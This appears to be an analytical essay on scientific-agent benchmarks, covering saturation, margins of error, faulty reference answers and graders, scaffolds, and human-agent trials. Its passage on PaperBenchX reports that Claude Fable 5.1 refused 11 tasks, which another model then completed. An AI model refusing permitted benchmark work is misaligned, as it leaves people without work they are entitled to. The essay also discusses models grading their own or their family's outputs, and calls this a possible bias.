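Even a small update to a scaffold can affect a model's accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where the model abandoned tasks much sooner.

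Two scaffolds can also get the same score while failing different tasks. Opus 4.5 passed 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that always picking the right scaffold for each task would give this model a score of 100%. That figure is inflated because it takes the best of three attempts after grading. Taking the best of three attempts in a single scaffold would also raise the score.

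In the logged runs where the original code broke, agents passed 95% of the time when they found the cause and made a targeted fix (269 runs), and 68% of the time when they abandoned the code and wrote their own version (59 runs). The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so task difficulty does not explain it. But agents may rewrite code mainly after a targeted fix has failed, so rewriting could be a sign that a run is already going badly as well as a cause of failure. The share of targeted fixes was 82% in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent.

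To measure consistency, the team ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI five more times on each task. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in whether it passed a task and in how many tokens it used. After each run, the team asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The agents passed 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was 32%.

No agent's confidence identified its own failures better than chance, so a researcher could not use low confidence to decide which answers to check first. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands were unrelated to the final result, since fixing them is a normal part of getting old code to run. However, there were few failures to identify. Five agents each attempted 39 tasks five times, and about 70 of these 975 runs failed, or about 14 per agent.

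### A small trial with people

A benchmark measures an agent working alone, but a scientist would usually work alongside it. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial with 20 published papers, ten from machine learning and ten from social science. Five people each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using an agent for five of the papers and working without it for the other five. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. When working without it, people could search the web but not use generative AI. Every session had a three-hour limit.

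Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after adjusting for differences between papers and people. The reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true speedup is probably larger than 2.11, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work once a person had started it.

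People matched the paper's result in 18 of 25 sessions with the agent and 15 of 25 without. The difference is small, and the five sessions that ran out of time more than account for it. The trial is good evidence that the agent saved time, but little evidence that it made the results more accurate.

All five participants also co-authored the study and knew when they were using the agent, so they may have unintentionally worked harder in one condition. All had master's degrees in data science and experience with this kind of work. The machine-learning papers had won awards, and award-winning papers may have better code than most. The study also does not account for the understanding of the code that a person gains from slow manual work.

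### The argument against retiring saturated benchmarks

When the leading agents tie near a benchmark's maximum score, developers usually move to a harder benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues call this "retire-and-replace" and argue that it throws away useful information.

Their argument rightly starts from the point that a tie in accuracy shows only that the agents are about equally accurate. They are also right that users care about cost, consistency, performance in new fields and time saved. For example, a journal that wanted to rerun the code of 500 papers would have a good reason to choose the agent that costs 60% less.

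The argument then depends on whether tied agents differ in these other properties and whether the old benchmark can measure the differences. The CORE-Bench results are convincing for cost and scaffolds but less so for consistency, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent passes 97% of its runs, two runs of the same task can give different results at most 5.8% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), compared with up to 50% for an agent that passes half its runs. As accuracy approaches 100%, there are also too few failures to test whether agents can detect their own errors.

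One way to measure agents near a benchmark's ceiling is to change the tasks slightly. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that frontier agents usually completed standard biology analyses, but chose input files by superficial clues, checked their inputs poorly and were easily distracted by irrelevant material. An unmodified benchmark that records only whether an agent finished would not detect these weaknesses.

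Nadgir and colleagues also argue that some faults in a benchmark become visible only once agents are good enough to reach them. The 31 problem tasks in CORE-Bench support this well. This is a reason to read the logs before retiring a benchmark, but not necessarily to keep using it afterwards.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a harder replacement would again measure only accuracy. That may be common practice, but a harder benchmark can also include costs and results from repeated runs, and its tasks leave more room for agents to differ in consistency.

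A user who wants the most capable model may need a harder test than CORE-Bench. For example, a geneticist may need an agent that can decide which analysis suits an unfamiliar dataset. Two agents that each rerun 38 of 39 papers could differ greatly at this, and more data on their cost or consistency in CORE-Bench would not show it. Rerunning someone else's code hardly requires this kind of judgment, which OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) says its benchmark tests. Nadgir and colleagues concede that harder successors to CORE-Bench may suit developers who want to compare accuracy. Harder tests may also suit users whose work is more difficult than CORE-Bench's tasks. Nadgir and colleagues' argument holds for users whose work resembles those tasks, who can choose among the tied agents by price, but it gives no reason to stop building harder tests.

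### BixBench, where repaired questions raised the scores

BixBench shows how much of a rise in scores can come from changes to the benchmark. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) described 296 questions based on 53 analyses by working bioinformaticians. A language model drafted the questions from the analysts' code, and analysts then approved, edited or rejected them. With open answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% and GPT-4o 9%. The team wrote that saturating BixBench would mark a major breakthrough.

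A later version of the benchmark has 205 questions. In February 2026, Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* reported scores on it for four agents, including the company's own product, Biomni Lab. None got much more than half the questions right, which did not match Phylo's users' reports of how helpful the agents were. Phylo looked into the failures and found that many were caused by flaws in the benchmark. Some questions did not specify a necessary choice, such as whether "benign" gene variants should include those labelled "likely benign". Some reference answers were wrong. In one case, the original analyst had run DESeq2 on normalised data, although DESeq2 needs raw counts.

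Phylo sampled questions from the benchmark, dropped some bad ones, repaired others and published 50 as BixBench-Verified-50. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), experts revised 17 of the 50, correcting 24 issues. Phylo then retested the same four agents.

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified-50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | +36.5 points |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | +35.6 points |
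| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | +25.8 points |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | +22.8 points |

Since the agents did not change, the gains of 23 to 37 points come from the changes to the questions. Some questions were repaired and bad ones were left out, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. Phylo chose which questions were fair, and it had an interest in the outcome because one of the agents was its own. That agent gained the most.

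Scores on the full benchmark rose from 17% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025 to 39.5% with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026. This gain of about 22 points came from better models and scaffolds, but the figure is approximate because the questions also changed between the two tests. Switching to the cleaned questions added another 26 points.

The rest of the rise came within months. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* tested three newer models with skill files, which are written instructions for particular kinds of analysis. Opus 4.7 answered 42 of the 50 questions correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 44 and GPT-5.5 answered 49, or 98%. GPT-5.5 also had web access and a second collection of skill files, so its lead can't be attributed to the model alone. Many of the other two agents' errors occurred because they could not download the reference data or software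 they needed.

Of the 81-point rise from 17% to 98%, roughly 26 points came from the questions and 55 from better agents. Skill files probably account for much of the 55. *SciAgent-Skills*, a free collection of such files for Claude Code and similar agents, reports raising a score from 65% to 92%.

Some scores on BixBench-Verified-50 are high largely because the format was easier. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92% for the company's agent, Axon, which used Opus 4.6. But Axon answered multiple-choice questions, and its final answer was the most common choice over five runs. The format alone can raise a score by almost 20 points. In tests of another agent, bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark* recorded 71.3% with open answers and 90.0% when the agent had to choose from a list. Axon's 92% is therefore not comparable with the 65.3% that Phylo measured for the same model.

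GPT-5.5 has the best result, 49 of 50 correct, which is about as high as the questions allow. Its one error concerned a database in which a more negative number means that a cancer cell depends more on a gene. The agent used the numbers as they stood, but the reference answer is based on higher values meaning greater dependence. Axon gave the same "wrong" answer in all five runs, both to this question and to two others that Mirror Physics considers faulty. When the company reworded the three questions, Axon got them right. To score 100% on the current wording, an agent would have to guess what the question's author meant.

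GPT-5.5 answered 49 questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 44. GPT-5.5 was right on only five or six questions that GPT-5.4 missed, which is too few to separate the two models once GPT-5.5's own error is counted. Its lead over Opus 4.7, which answered 42 correctly, is large enough to separate them, but the difference in web access could explain it. Mirror Physics calls the question set saturated and wants harder benchmarks. One successor, BixBench3, replaces single questions with whole studies.

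The original questions may be less broken than Phylo's results suggest. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (September 2026) describes an agent that scored about 88% in three subject areas of the full 205-question benchmark. Earlier systems scored 30% to 42% overall. These areas may contain few faulty questions, or the agent may have learned to make the same choices as the benchmark's authors. A more lenient grader would also raise the score.

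### BioMysteryBench, where the ceiling is unknown

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a way to avoid disputed reference answers. The question writers based each answer on a known but hidden fact about the sample, rather than on a scientist's analysis. For example, an agent might receive gene-activity data from two groups of cells and have to work out which gene the experimenters had switched off. It can use any method, and the right answer does not depend on which one it chooses, unlike the gene count in the mouse example.

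This design also allows questions that no human can answer. Up to five experts attempted each of the 99 questions, and 23 went unsolved. Question writers had to show that the data contain the necessary signal, but checking for a known answer is much easier than finding an unknown one, so some of the 23 may be impossible in practice.

Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the questions that human experts had solved and 23.5% on those they had not. It was also less consistent on the second group. Among the questions that it got right at least once in five runs, it got 86% of the human-solved ones right four or five times, compared with 44% of the others.

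The testing company Vals AI has a public leaderboard, *BioMysteryBench* (2026), for which it runs every model in the same scaffold, three times per task. The top entries on 5 November 2026 were as follows:

| Model | Score | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.1% | $2.95 | 18 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.6% | $0.37 | 9 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | $1.72 | 5 min |
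| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.3% | $2.95 | 12 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.3% | $3.29 | 37 min |

The top three models are within 2 points of each other. Based on the published numbers of failed runs, Vals AI appears to have run 90 tasks three times each, so the leader passed 219 of 270 runs and the second model 215. For a benchmark of this size, Wang's rule gives a margin of about 8 points, which covers the top nine models. Averaging three runs should narrow the margin somewhat, but not to 2 points. The leaderboard's error bars, like Terminal-Bench's, reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks.

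BioMysteryBench therefore no longer separates the leading models, but whether it is saturated depends on the highest score a model could reach. Some of the questions the experts failed to solve are solvable, since Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model had solved 30% of them by April. If they were all impossible, the highest reachable score would be between 74% and 84%, depending on which nine tasks Vals AI left out, and the leading models would already have reached it. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the questions the experts failed, but in only one or two of five runs, so a more consistent model could score higher, unless those successes were lucky guesses.

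The evidence points to stagnation more than saturation. Separate scores for the two groups of questions would help settle this, as would a review of the tasks that every model fails. Until then, the choice among the leading models depends on the properties that Nadgir and colleagues recommend measuring. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about an eighth as much per run as Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra has the same score as Claude Opus 5 but finishes in about an eighth of the time.

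## Benchmarks with low scores and tied leaders

A harder benchmark leaves the best models room to improve, but it may not show which of them is best. The clearest example is BixBench3, the successor to BixBench. The top model reproduces about half of the required results, but at least ten others have scores too close to distinguish from it with only 20 tasks.

### How a published study becomes a graph of files

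BixBench3 grades the intermediate files that an analysis produces as well as its final results. Koch and colleagues took 138 published data files from 20 studies and worked out which files depend on which others. This gives each study a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from the raw data to each later file and never form a loop. The 56 files at depth 1, such as a table of how many RNA fragments belong to each gene, come straight from the raw data. The 44 files at depth 2 need another step, such as testing which genes differ between two groups. The 38 files at depth 3 or more need at least one further step, such as looking for biological pathways that contain unusually many of those genes.

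One task concerns roundworms that lack a gene called *tcer-1*. The agent receives sequencing data for two kinds of RNA from normal worms and two mutant strains. It analyses each kind separately, then combines the results to find coordinated changes in gene regulation. This task has 14 graded files, while nine of the 20 tasks have only four, according to the task index that Koch and colleagues published with the data. A mistake in one file can carry over into every file that depends on it.

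A program grades each file by comparing it with the published version on one or more measures and multiplying the results. In the invented mouse study from earlier, the agent found 371 genes, all of them among the paper's 412. Its F1 score is 0.95. This score combines the share of the paper's genes that the agent found with the share of the agent's genes that are correct. If the file gives the size of each gene's change, the program also calculates Lin's concordance correlation, which reaches 1 only when the two sets of numbers are equal, not just proportional. The agent would then need a concordance of about 0.85 to reach the pass mark of 0.80. Multiplying makes the standard strict, because a file that scores 0.90 on each of three measures gets 0.73 and fails.

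The pass mark may be too high. To help set it, experts rated 25 files, all produced by the model GLM 5.2, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or higher meant that any differences left the main interpretation intact. Files rated 4 or higher had an average score of 0.80, which Koch and colleagues made the pass mark. Some files in any group score below its average, so this rule probably fails a fair number of files that experts would accept. The highest score a competent agent could get is therefore uncertain.

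### Why BixBench3 cannot rank the leaders

In August 2026, Koch and colleagues reported results for 13 models, which each attempted every task once in the same scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an average of 48% of each task's files. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reproduced 47%, while GLM 5.2, from China's Zhipu AI, and Claude Opus 4.8 each reproduced 46%. An average run took 6.8 hours, processed 102 million tokens and cost $43. The largest runs reached the 24-hour limit, a billion tokens or $525.

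The leaderboard has changed since then. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks*, the web page of the company behind BixBench3, lists 20 models as of 16 October. The newer results from Koch and colleagues put the following models on top:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3% | $59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.5% | $65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.2% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | $44 |
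| Grok 4.6 | 48.8% | $65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | $34 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | $15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | $13 |

By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, a benchmark of 20 pass/fail tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points. BixBench3 should have a smaller margin because each task gives credit for several files. If those files passed or failed independently, the margin would be about 9 points, but files from one study depend on each other, so the real margin probably lies between 9 and 22 points. The top four models in August were within 2 points of each other, and the current top four are within about 3. Even a 9-point margin covers the top eleven models, and a 22-point margin covers the top fifteen.

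In a task with four files, each file is worth 1.25 points of the overall score, which is more than Gemini 4 Argon's 0.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1, the next model in the ranking.

A few tasks can make a large difference to a model's rank. Claude Opus 5 came seventh in August with 41%, largely because it put results in the wrong format on three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, so the grader treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 would have scored 45.5%, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.8%. Leaving out tasks on which Opus 5 did badly favours it, so the adjusted ranking is not fairer. Following a file specification is also a skill, and most of the other models managed it. But a biologist could fix a wrong column name in a minute and would not want it to count as much as a wrong analysis.

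Adding studies would narrow the margin only slowly. Even if all files were independent, narrowing it to 2 points would take about 430 studies. At $43 per run, testing one model on all of them would cost about $19,000. Finding enough studies might be harder, because each needs public raw data, at least four published result files and an analysis that fits within 24 hours on one machine.

Price is a better basis than rank for choosing among the leaders. The top ten models cost from $13 to $65 per task, and the two cheapest score within 6 points of the leader.

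### What the average hides

Models did worst on the later files, but difficulty did not rise steadily with depth. Averaged over the 13 models in the August paper, the pass rate was 30% at depth 1, 44% at depth 2 and 24% at depth 3 or more. If errors simply built up along the chain, the pass rate should be lower at depth 2 than at depth 1. It may be higher because the files differ in how exactly they must match the published results. If an agent's gene counts are all 20% too high, their concordance with the published counts falls, but the ratios between two groups of animals stay the same. A depth-2 table of ratios could therefore pass even though the depth-1 table of counts had failed.

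The size of the raw data made a larger difference. Models averaged 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data, 34% on those with 50 to 100, and 10% on those with more than 100. Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets leave more time for early errors to accumulate. The fixed time limit and hardware may also explain part of the drop, since a slow but correct analysis of a large dataset may not finish in time.

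Models with similar averages often did well on different tasks. The rank correlation between two models' scores across the tasks ranged from -0.27 to 0.99. Koch and colleagues interpret this as distinct expertise and blind spots, citing a task on gene regulation in fruit flies. GLM 5.2 scored 50% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 25%, although their averages are only about 3 points apart. But the task has four graded files, so GLM 5.2 passed only one more than GPT-5.5. With one run per model, that is weak evidence of expertise.

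Koch and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 read a record of every run and tag it with up to ten kinds of failure, such as using the wrong method or stopping early. Over the 20 tasks, the three best models received 31 to 51 tags each, and the two worst received 102 and 117. Models with more tags tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of -0.92 across the 13 models.

The correlation between tags and scores partly reflects how the tags were defined and assigned. Koch and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a summary of each run's grades, which may have influenced its tags. Some tags also imply a lower score by definition. For example, a run is tagged as stopping early only if at least one required file is missing. Because the models' scores range from 0% to 48%, the correlation mostly describes the difference between weak and strong models, not differences among the leaders.

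### AstaBench, where one category decides the order

AstaBench has far more problems than BixBench3, about 2,400, but its overall ranking depends heavily on one part of the test. The benchmark comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, and has four categories: understanding the scientific literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a research project from start to finish. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) gives these results from April:

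| Agent | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% |
| Asta v0 (Ai2's own agent, from 2025) | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% |

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in three of the four categories, though only narrowly in literature, and cost less than half as much per problem. Opus 4.7 came first overall because of its lead on complete research projects. If the overall score is a plain average of the four categories, that lead must be more than 20 points.

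Ai2 points out that a Claude model graded the research projects. A grader may give higher scores to work by its own model family, for example because it shares the family's style or overlooks the same errors. The lead is too large for a slight bias to explain all of it, but regrading the same projects with models from other companies would show how much of it remains. The possible bias matters less when comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, since both belong to the same family. Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the projects, which accounts for nearly all of its 2.7-point overall lead.

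The update gives no error bars. If all 2,400 problems were independent and counted equally, the paired margin would be about 2 points, and three of the six gaps between adjacent models in the table would still be smaller than that. If the categories count equally instead, the one with the fewest problems contributes much more of the noise. For instance, a category of 100 pass/fail problems would have its own margin of about 10 points and add about 2.5 points to the overall margin. Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 probably exceeds the sampling noise, but its lead over Opus 4.6 may not.

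Scores from different dates also need careful comparison, because a change to the grader or the task instructions could look like progress or decline unless older agents are regraded or retested. Ai2 replaced the model that graded the research projects when its provider withdrew it, found the new grader stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code, and regraded the older agents. According to an update to Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), an earlier change to the instructions for the paper-search task had raised general-purpose agents' scores on that task.

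In 2025, Ai2's best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps in AstaBench's hardest research projects, but it completed only 3% of the projects perfectly. An agent that gets each step right 65% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 3% of eight-step projects (0.65⁸ ≈ 0.03). This is only a rough model, because real steps depend on each other, but it means that a low completion rate alone does not show that agents have a separate problem with combining steps.

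### PaperBenchX, where partial progress is common

A year later, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between partial and complete work in other fields. Agents had to reproduce the main experiment from each of 93 papers. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) had set a similar task with 20 machine-learning papers, which it divided into 8,316 graded items. PaperBenchX covers six fields, including chemistry, biology and robotics, but 70 of its 93 tasks involve antennas, radio waves or optics, so its overall score mostly reflects how well agents simulate electromagnetic waves.

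The agent receives the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the field's specialist software. It must write a program that regenerates the results. The evaluators then delete the agent's output files, rerun the program without internet access and grade only what it produces. The agent therefore gets no credit for copying the paper's numbers into a results file.

Experts wrote a median of 38 grading criteria per task. The score for a task is:

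R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9. Ten combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and these were the top five:

| Model | Scaffold | Average score | Full reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% | 13 of 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 58.2% | 12 of 93 |
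| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 11 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 55.1% | 9 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 52.5% | 7 of 93 |

Full reproductions do not separate the top four. Under McNemar's test, a lead must be at least six papers to be significant, and GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only four. It leads Opus 5 by six, which would be significant only if GPT-6 Astra also reproduced every paper that Opus 5 fully reproduced. Only 22 of the 93 papers were fully reproduced by any of the ten combinations, so the other 71 do not affect this ranking.

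Average scores are more informative because they use all 93 tasks, but Wu and colleagues report them without error bars. If a model's task scores typically differ from its average by about 25 points, which is a guess, the margin of error for comparing two models on the same tasks is about 5 points. The top four models are within 4 points of each other, so the gaps between them would fall within that margin, while GPT-6 Astra's 6.6-point lead over Opus 5 would exceed it.

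Three features of the test make small gaps even harder to interpret:

- **The scaffolds differ.** The two OpenAI models ran in Codex and all the others ran in Claude Code, including those from other companies.
- **Some scores combine two models.** Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks, and Opus 5 did them instead. Fable 5.1's score of 58.2% therefore includes work by a model that scored 52.5% on its own.
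- **One of the competitors is also the grader.** GPT-5.6 Sol judged every criterion that required scientific interpretation, including those for its own work and for GPT-6 Astra's. Fixed programs checked properties such as units and numerical tolerances, which limits the possible bias. But a slight preference for OpenAI's models would be enough to produce GPT-6 Astra's 0.9-point lead.

The benchmark is more useful for showing where agents fall short. Wu and colleagues divide the criteria into three groups: setting up the scientific model (average score 63%), running it (62%), and showing that the results support the paper's claim (43%). Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both of the first two groups, only 53 were full reproductions. The drop of about 20 points from the second group to the third is much larger than the differences between the leading models.

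### GeneBench-Pro, where low scores still separate some models

Scores on GeneBench-Pro are lower than the average scores on BixBench3 or PaperBenchX but separate the leading models better. OpenAI developed the benchmark from the 103 problems of the original GeneBench, dropping three, substantially redesigning 54 and adding 29 (Li and Ho, *GeneBench-Pro*, 2026).

One problem concerns a hereditary disease that a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty gene. One parent has tested negative, and the agent must estimate the remaining risk from raw test data. It has to decide which signals in the data are real gene faults, estimate how often the test misses carriers, and calculate the risk for all potential partners, including those who never took the test. The prompt defines the quantities to estimate but doesn't list these steps.

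Li and Ho use simulated data, which lets them check that the correct answer is recoverable from what the agent sees. They also try plausible but wrong analyses to make sure these give clearly different numbers. A run passes only if every required number is within a set tolerance, so an agent that makes one mistake at the end gets the same score as one that fails at the start.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems (95% interval 22.5% to 35.1%), averaged over ten attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 23.3% (17.8% to 29.2%). The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 16.0% (11.0% to 21.2%), averaged over five attempts. Li and Ho calculated these intervals by resampling both the problems and the attempts, so unlike Terminal-Bench's error bars, they include uncertainty from the choice of problems.

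Sol's 12.7-point lead over Opus 4.8 exceeds the margin for independent results, about 8 points, so the benchmark separates these two models. Sol's 5.4-point lead over Terra is slightly below even the smaller margin for a paired comparison, about 6 points, so the benchmark does not separate those two. OpenAI also ran its models in a "Pro" mode, in which Sol's pass rate was 31.5%, within the noise of its ordinary result.

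Outsiders have a smaller test. OpenAI published ten problems and gave another 50 to the testing company Artificial Analysis. On those 50, Sol passed 16.3% and Terra 16.2%, so the difference between them disappears. Sol remains clearly ahead of Opus 4.8, which passed 4.8%. On the ten public problems, the error bars for both Sol and Opus 4.8 extend more than 20 points in each direction, so this set is almost useless for ranking models.

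OpenAI built the test that its own models lead, so the test could be biased in their favour. OpenAI worried about the opposite, because it had used GPT models to find weaknesses in draft problems and make them harder. This could have removed problems that GPT models happened to find easy. Both biases are hard to rule out without a comparable set of problems from someone else.

The amount of reasoning has a large effect on the result. Li and Ho tested GPT-5.6 Sol at six settings:

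| Reasoning level | Pass rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 1,400 |
| Low | 14.4% | 5,600 |
| Medium | 22.5% | 14,400 |
| High | 24.4% | 19,500 |
| Extra high | 26.8% | 25,700 |
| Maximum | 28.7% | 33,200 |

Most of the gain from more reasoning comes at the lower settings. Going from medium to maximum more than doubles the tokens and adds 6 points, about the same as the gap between Sol and Terra, so comparing models at different settings could change their ranking. But more reasoning does not fully explain the improvement over older models. GPT-5.2 used 52,000 tokens at its highest setting, more than Sol did, and passed only 4.9% of the problems.

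OpenAI released the benchmark in June 2026 and predicted that models might saturate it by the end of the year if progress continued at the same pace. That pace was unusually fast: the best pass rate outside Pro mode had just risen from 12.0% with GPT-5.5 to 28.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol failed every attempt at 46% of the problems (about 59), and a model would have to solve most of these to get close to the maximum score.

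Results for GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on the other benchmarks suggest slower progress. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 1 point on BixBench3 and 4 points on PaperBenchX, both within the noise. Gains of that size on GeneBench-Pro would leave it far from saturated. This evidence is only indirect, because BixBench3 specifies the methods and PaperBenchX provides the paper, while agents must choose their own methods on GeneBench-Pro. A model could improve much more at choosing methods than at carrying out a given plan.

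### How current benchmarks compare

The table includes the benchmarks from the previous section. For GeneBench-Pro it leaves out Pro mode, and for PaperBenchX it gives average scores.

| Benchmark | Date of scores | Tasks | Top scores | Do the gaps exceed the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 2026 | 39 | 100%, then five agents at 97.4% | No, 14 of 20 agents are tied |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 2026 | 50 | 98%, 88%, 84% | Only between first and third, which had different web access |
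| BioMysteryBench | November 2026 | About 90 | 81.1%, 79.6%, 79.3% | No, the top nine are tied |
| BixBench3 | October 2026 | 20 (138 files) | 52.3%, 51.5%, 50.2%, 49.2% | No, at least the top eleven are tied |
| AstaBench | April 2026 | About 2,400 | 58.0%, 55.3%, 54.5% | Unclear, and the order depends on a category that a Claude model graded |
| PaperBenchX | October 2026 | 93 | 59.1%, 58.2%, 58.0%, 55.1% | Probably not among the top four |
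| GeneBench-Pro | June 2026 | 129 | 28.7%, 23.3%, 16.5%, 16.0% | Yes between first and fourth, not between first and second |

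## Faulty tasks, faulty graders and pass/fail scoring

The margins of error in the previous sections assume that the grader records every pass and failure correctly. When it doesn't, a gap can exceed the margin without reflecting any difference between the models. On 100 questions from PHYBench, a set of physics problems with one final answer each, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. Wang's rule gives a margin of about 10 points, so the benchmark seemed to separate them easily. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check 56 questions that Sol had repeatedly failed. In 40 cases, Sol's answer was right and the grading program had rejected it. In 13 more, the question or its reference answer was faulty. With a better grader and without the 13 faulty questions, the models tied, with Sol at 90.2%, Gemini at 89.9% and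 Claude Fable 5 at 87.6%.

Some faults lower scores without changing the ranking. If 20 of 100 tasks have wrong reference answers, a model that can solve 90% of the tasks scores about 72%, and one that can solve 60% scores about 48%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the order stays the same. The order can change when a fault affects some models more than others, such as when one model writes formulas in a form the grading program can't interpret.

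### Wrong reference answers and broken tasks

Some reference answers are impossible. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) gives an example from SciBench, a set of college science problems. Two events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the chance that at least one happens is 0.9, so the chance that both happen is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4. The reference answer is 0.9, which is higher than the probability of either event.

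Faults in research tasks are often mismatches between two parts that each look fine alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes BenchGuard, a tool that has language models compare each task's instructions, reference program, grading script and software setup. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped review, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all 12. One task told the agent to analyse a file of heart recordings, but the reference program read a different file. Another asked for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched for drug names.

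BenchGuard also found a fault that the experts behind BixBench-Verified-50 had missed. The reference program for one gene-activity question drops two samples that the question does not mention, so an agent that uses all the data gets a different answer. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* adds that some of BixBench's reference analyses reproduce the stored answer without answering the question as written.

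Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed 194 to the question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. The model's share of all failures is probably higher. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that Sol had failed in every attempt, which is more likely to happen with a broken question than a hard one.

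The corrected scores need similar caution. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team dropped 86 of the 202 questions. Sol had failed all 86 in a separate set of runs, so dropping them could alone have raised its score to about 82%. This selection also favours Sol over the other models, because nobody checked the questions that they had failed and Sol had passed.

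CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives cleaner evidence. Physicists checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, while keeping the same grader. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 32 and 28 percentage points. The ranking of the three models did not change.

Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-terminal tasks, provides a larger test of how repairs affect a ranking. In May 2026 its maintainers fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. In one task, the instructions asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found mismatches between instructions and tests in more than half of the 28 tasks. Twelve tasks relied on software or web content that had changed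 since release. Some tasks also had time or memory limits that were too tight.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Most scores rose, by up to 12 points, but the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were too hard for weak agents even without the fault, and some repairs made the tests stricter. Rankings on the two versions were similar (rank correlation 0.958), but agents moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most and climbed three places. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The pass rate on each of the five rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

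Benchmark makers have a reason not to fix such faults. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that these makers want AI companies to adopt their work and don't like to point out its flaws, while users want scores they can compare without tracking versions.

### Shortcuts

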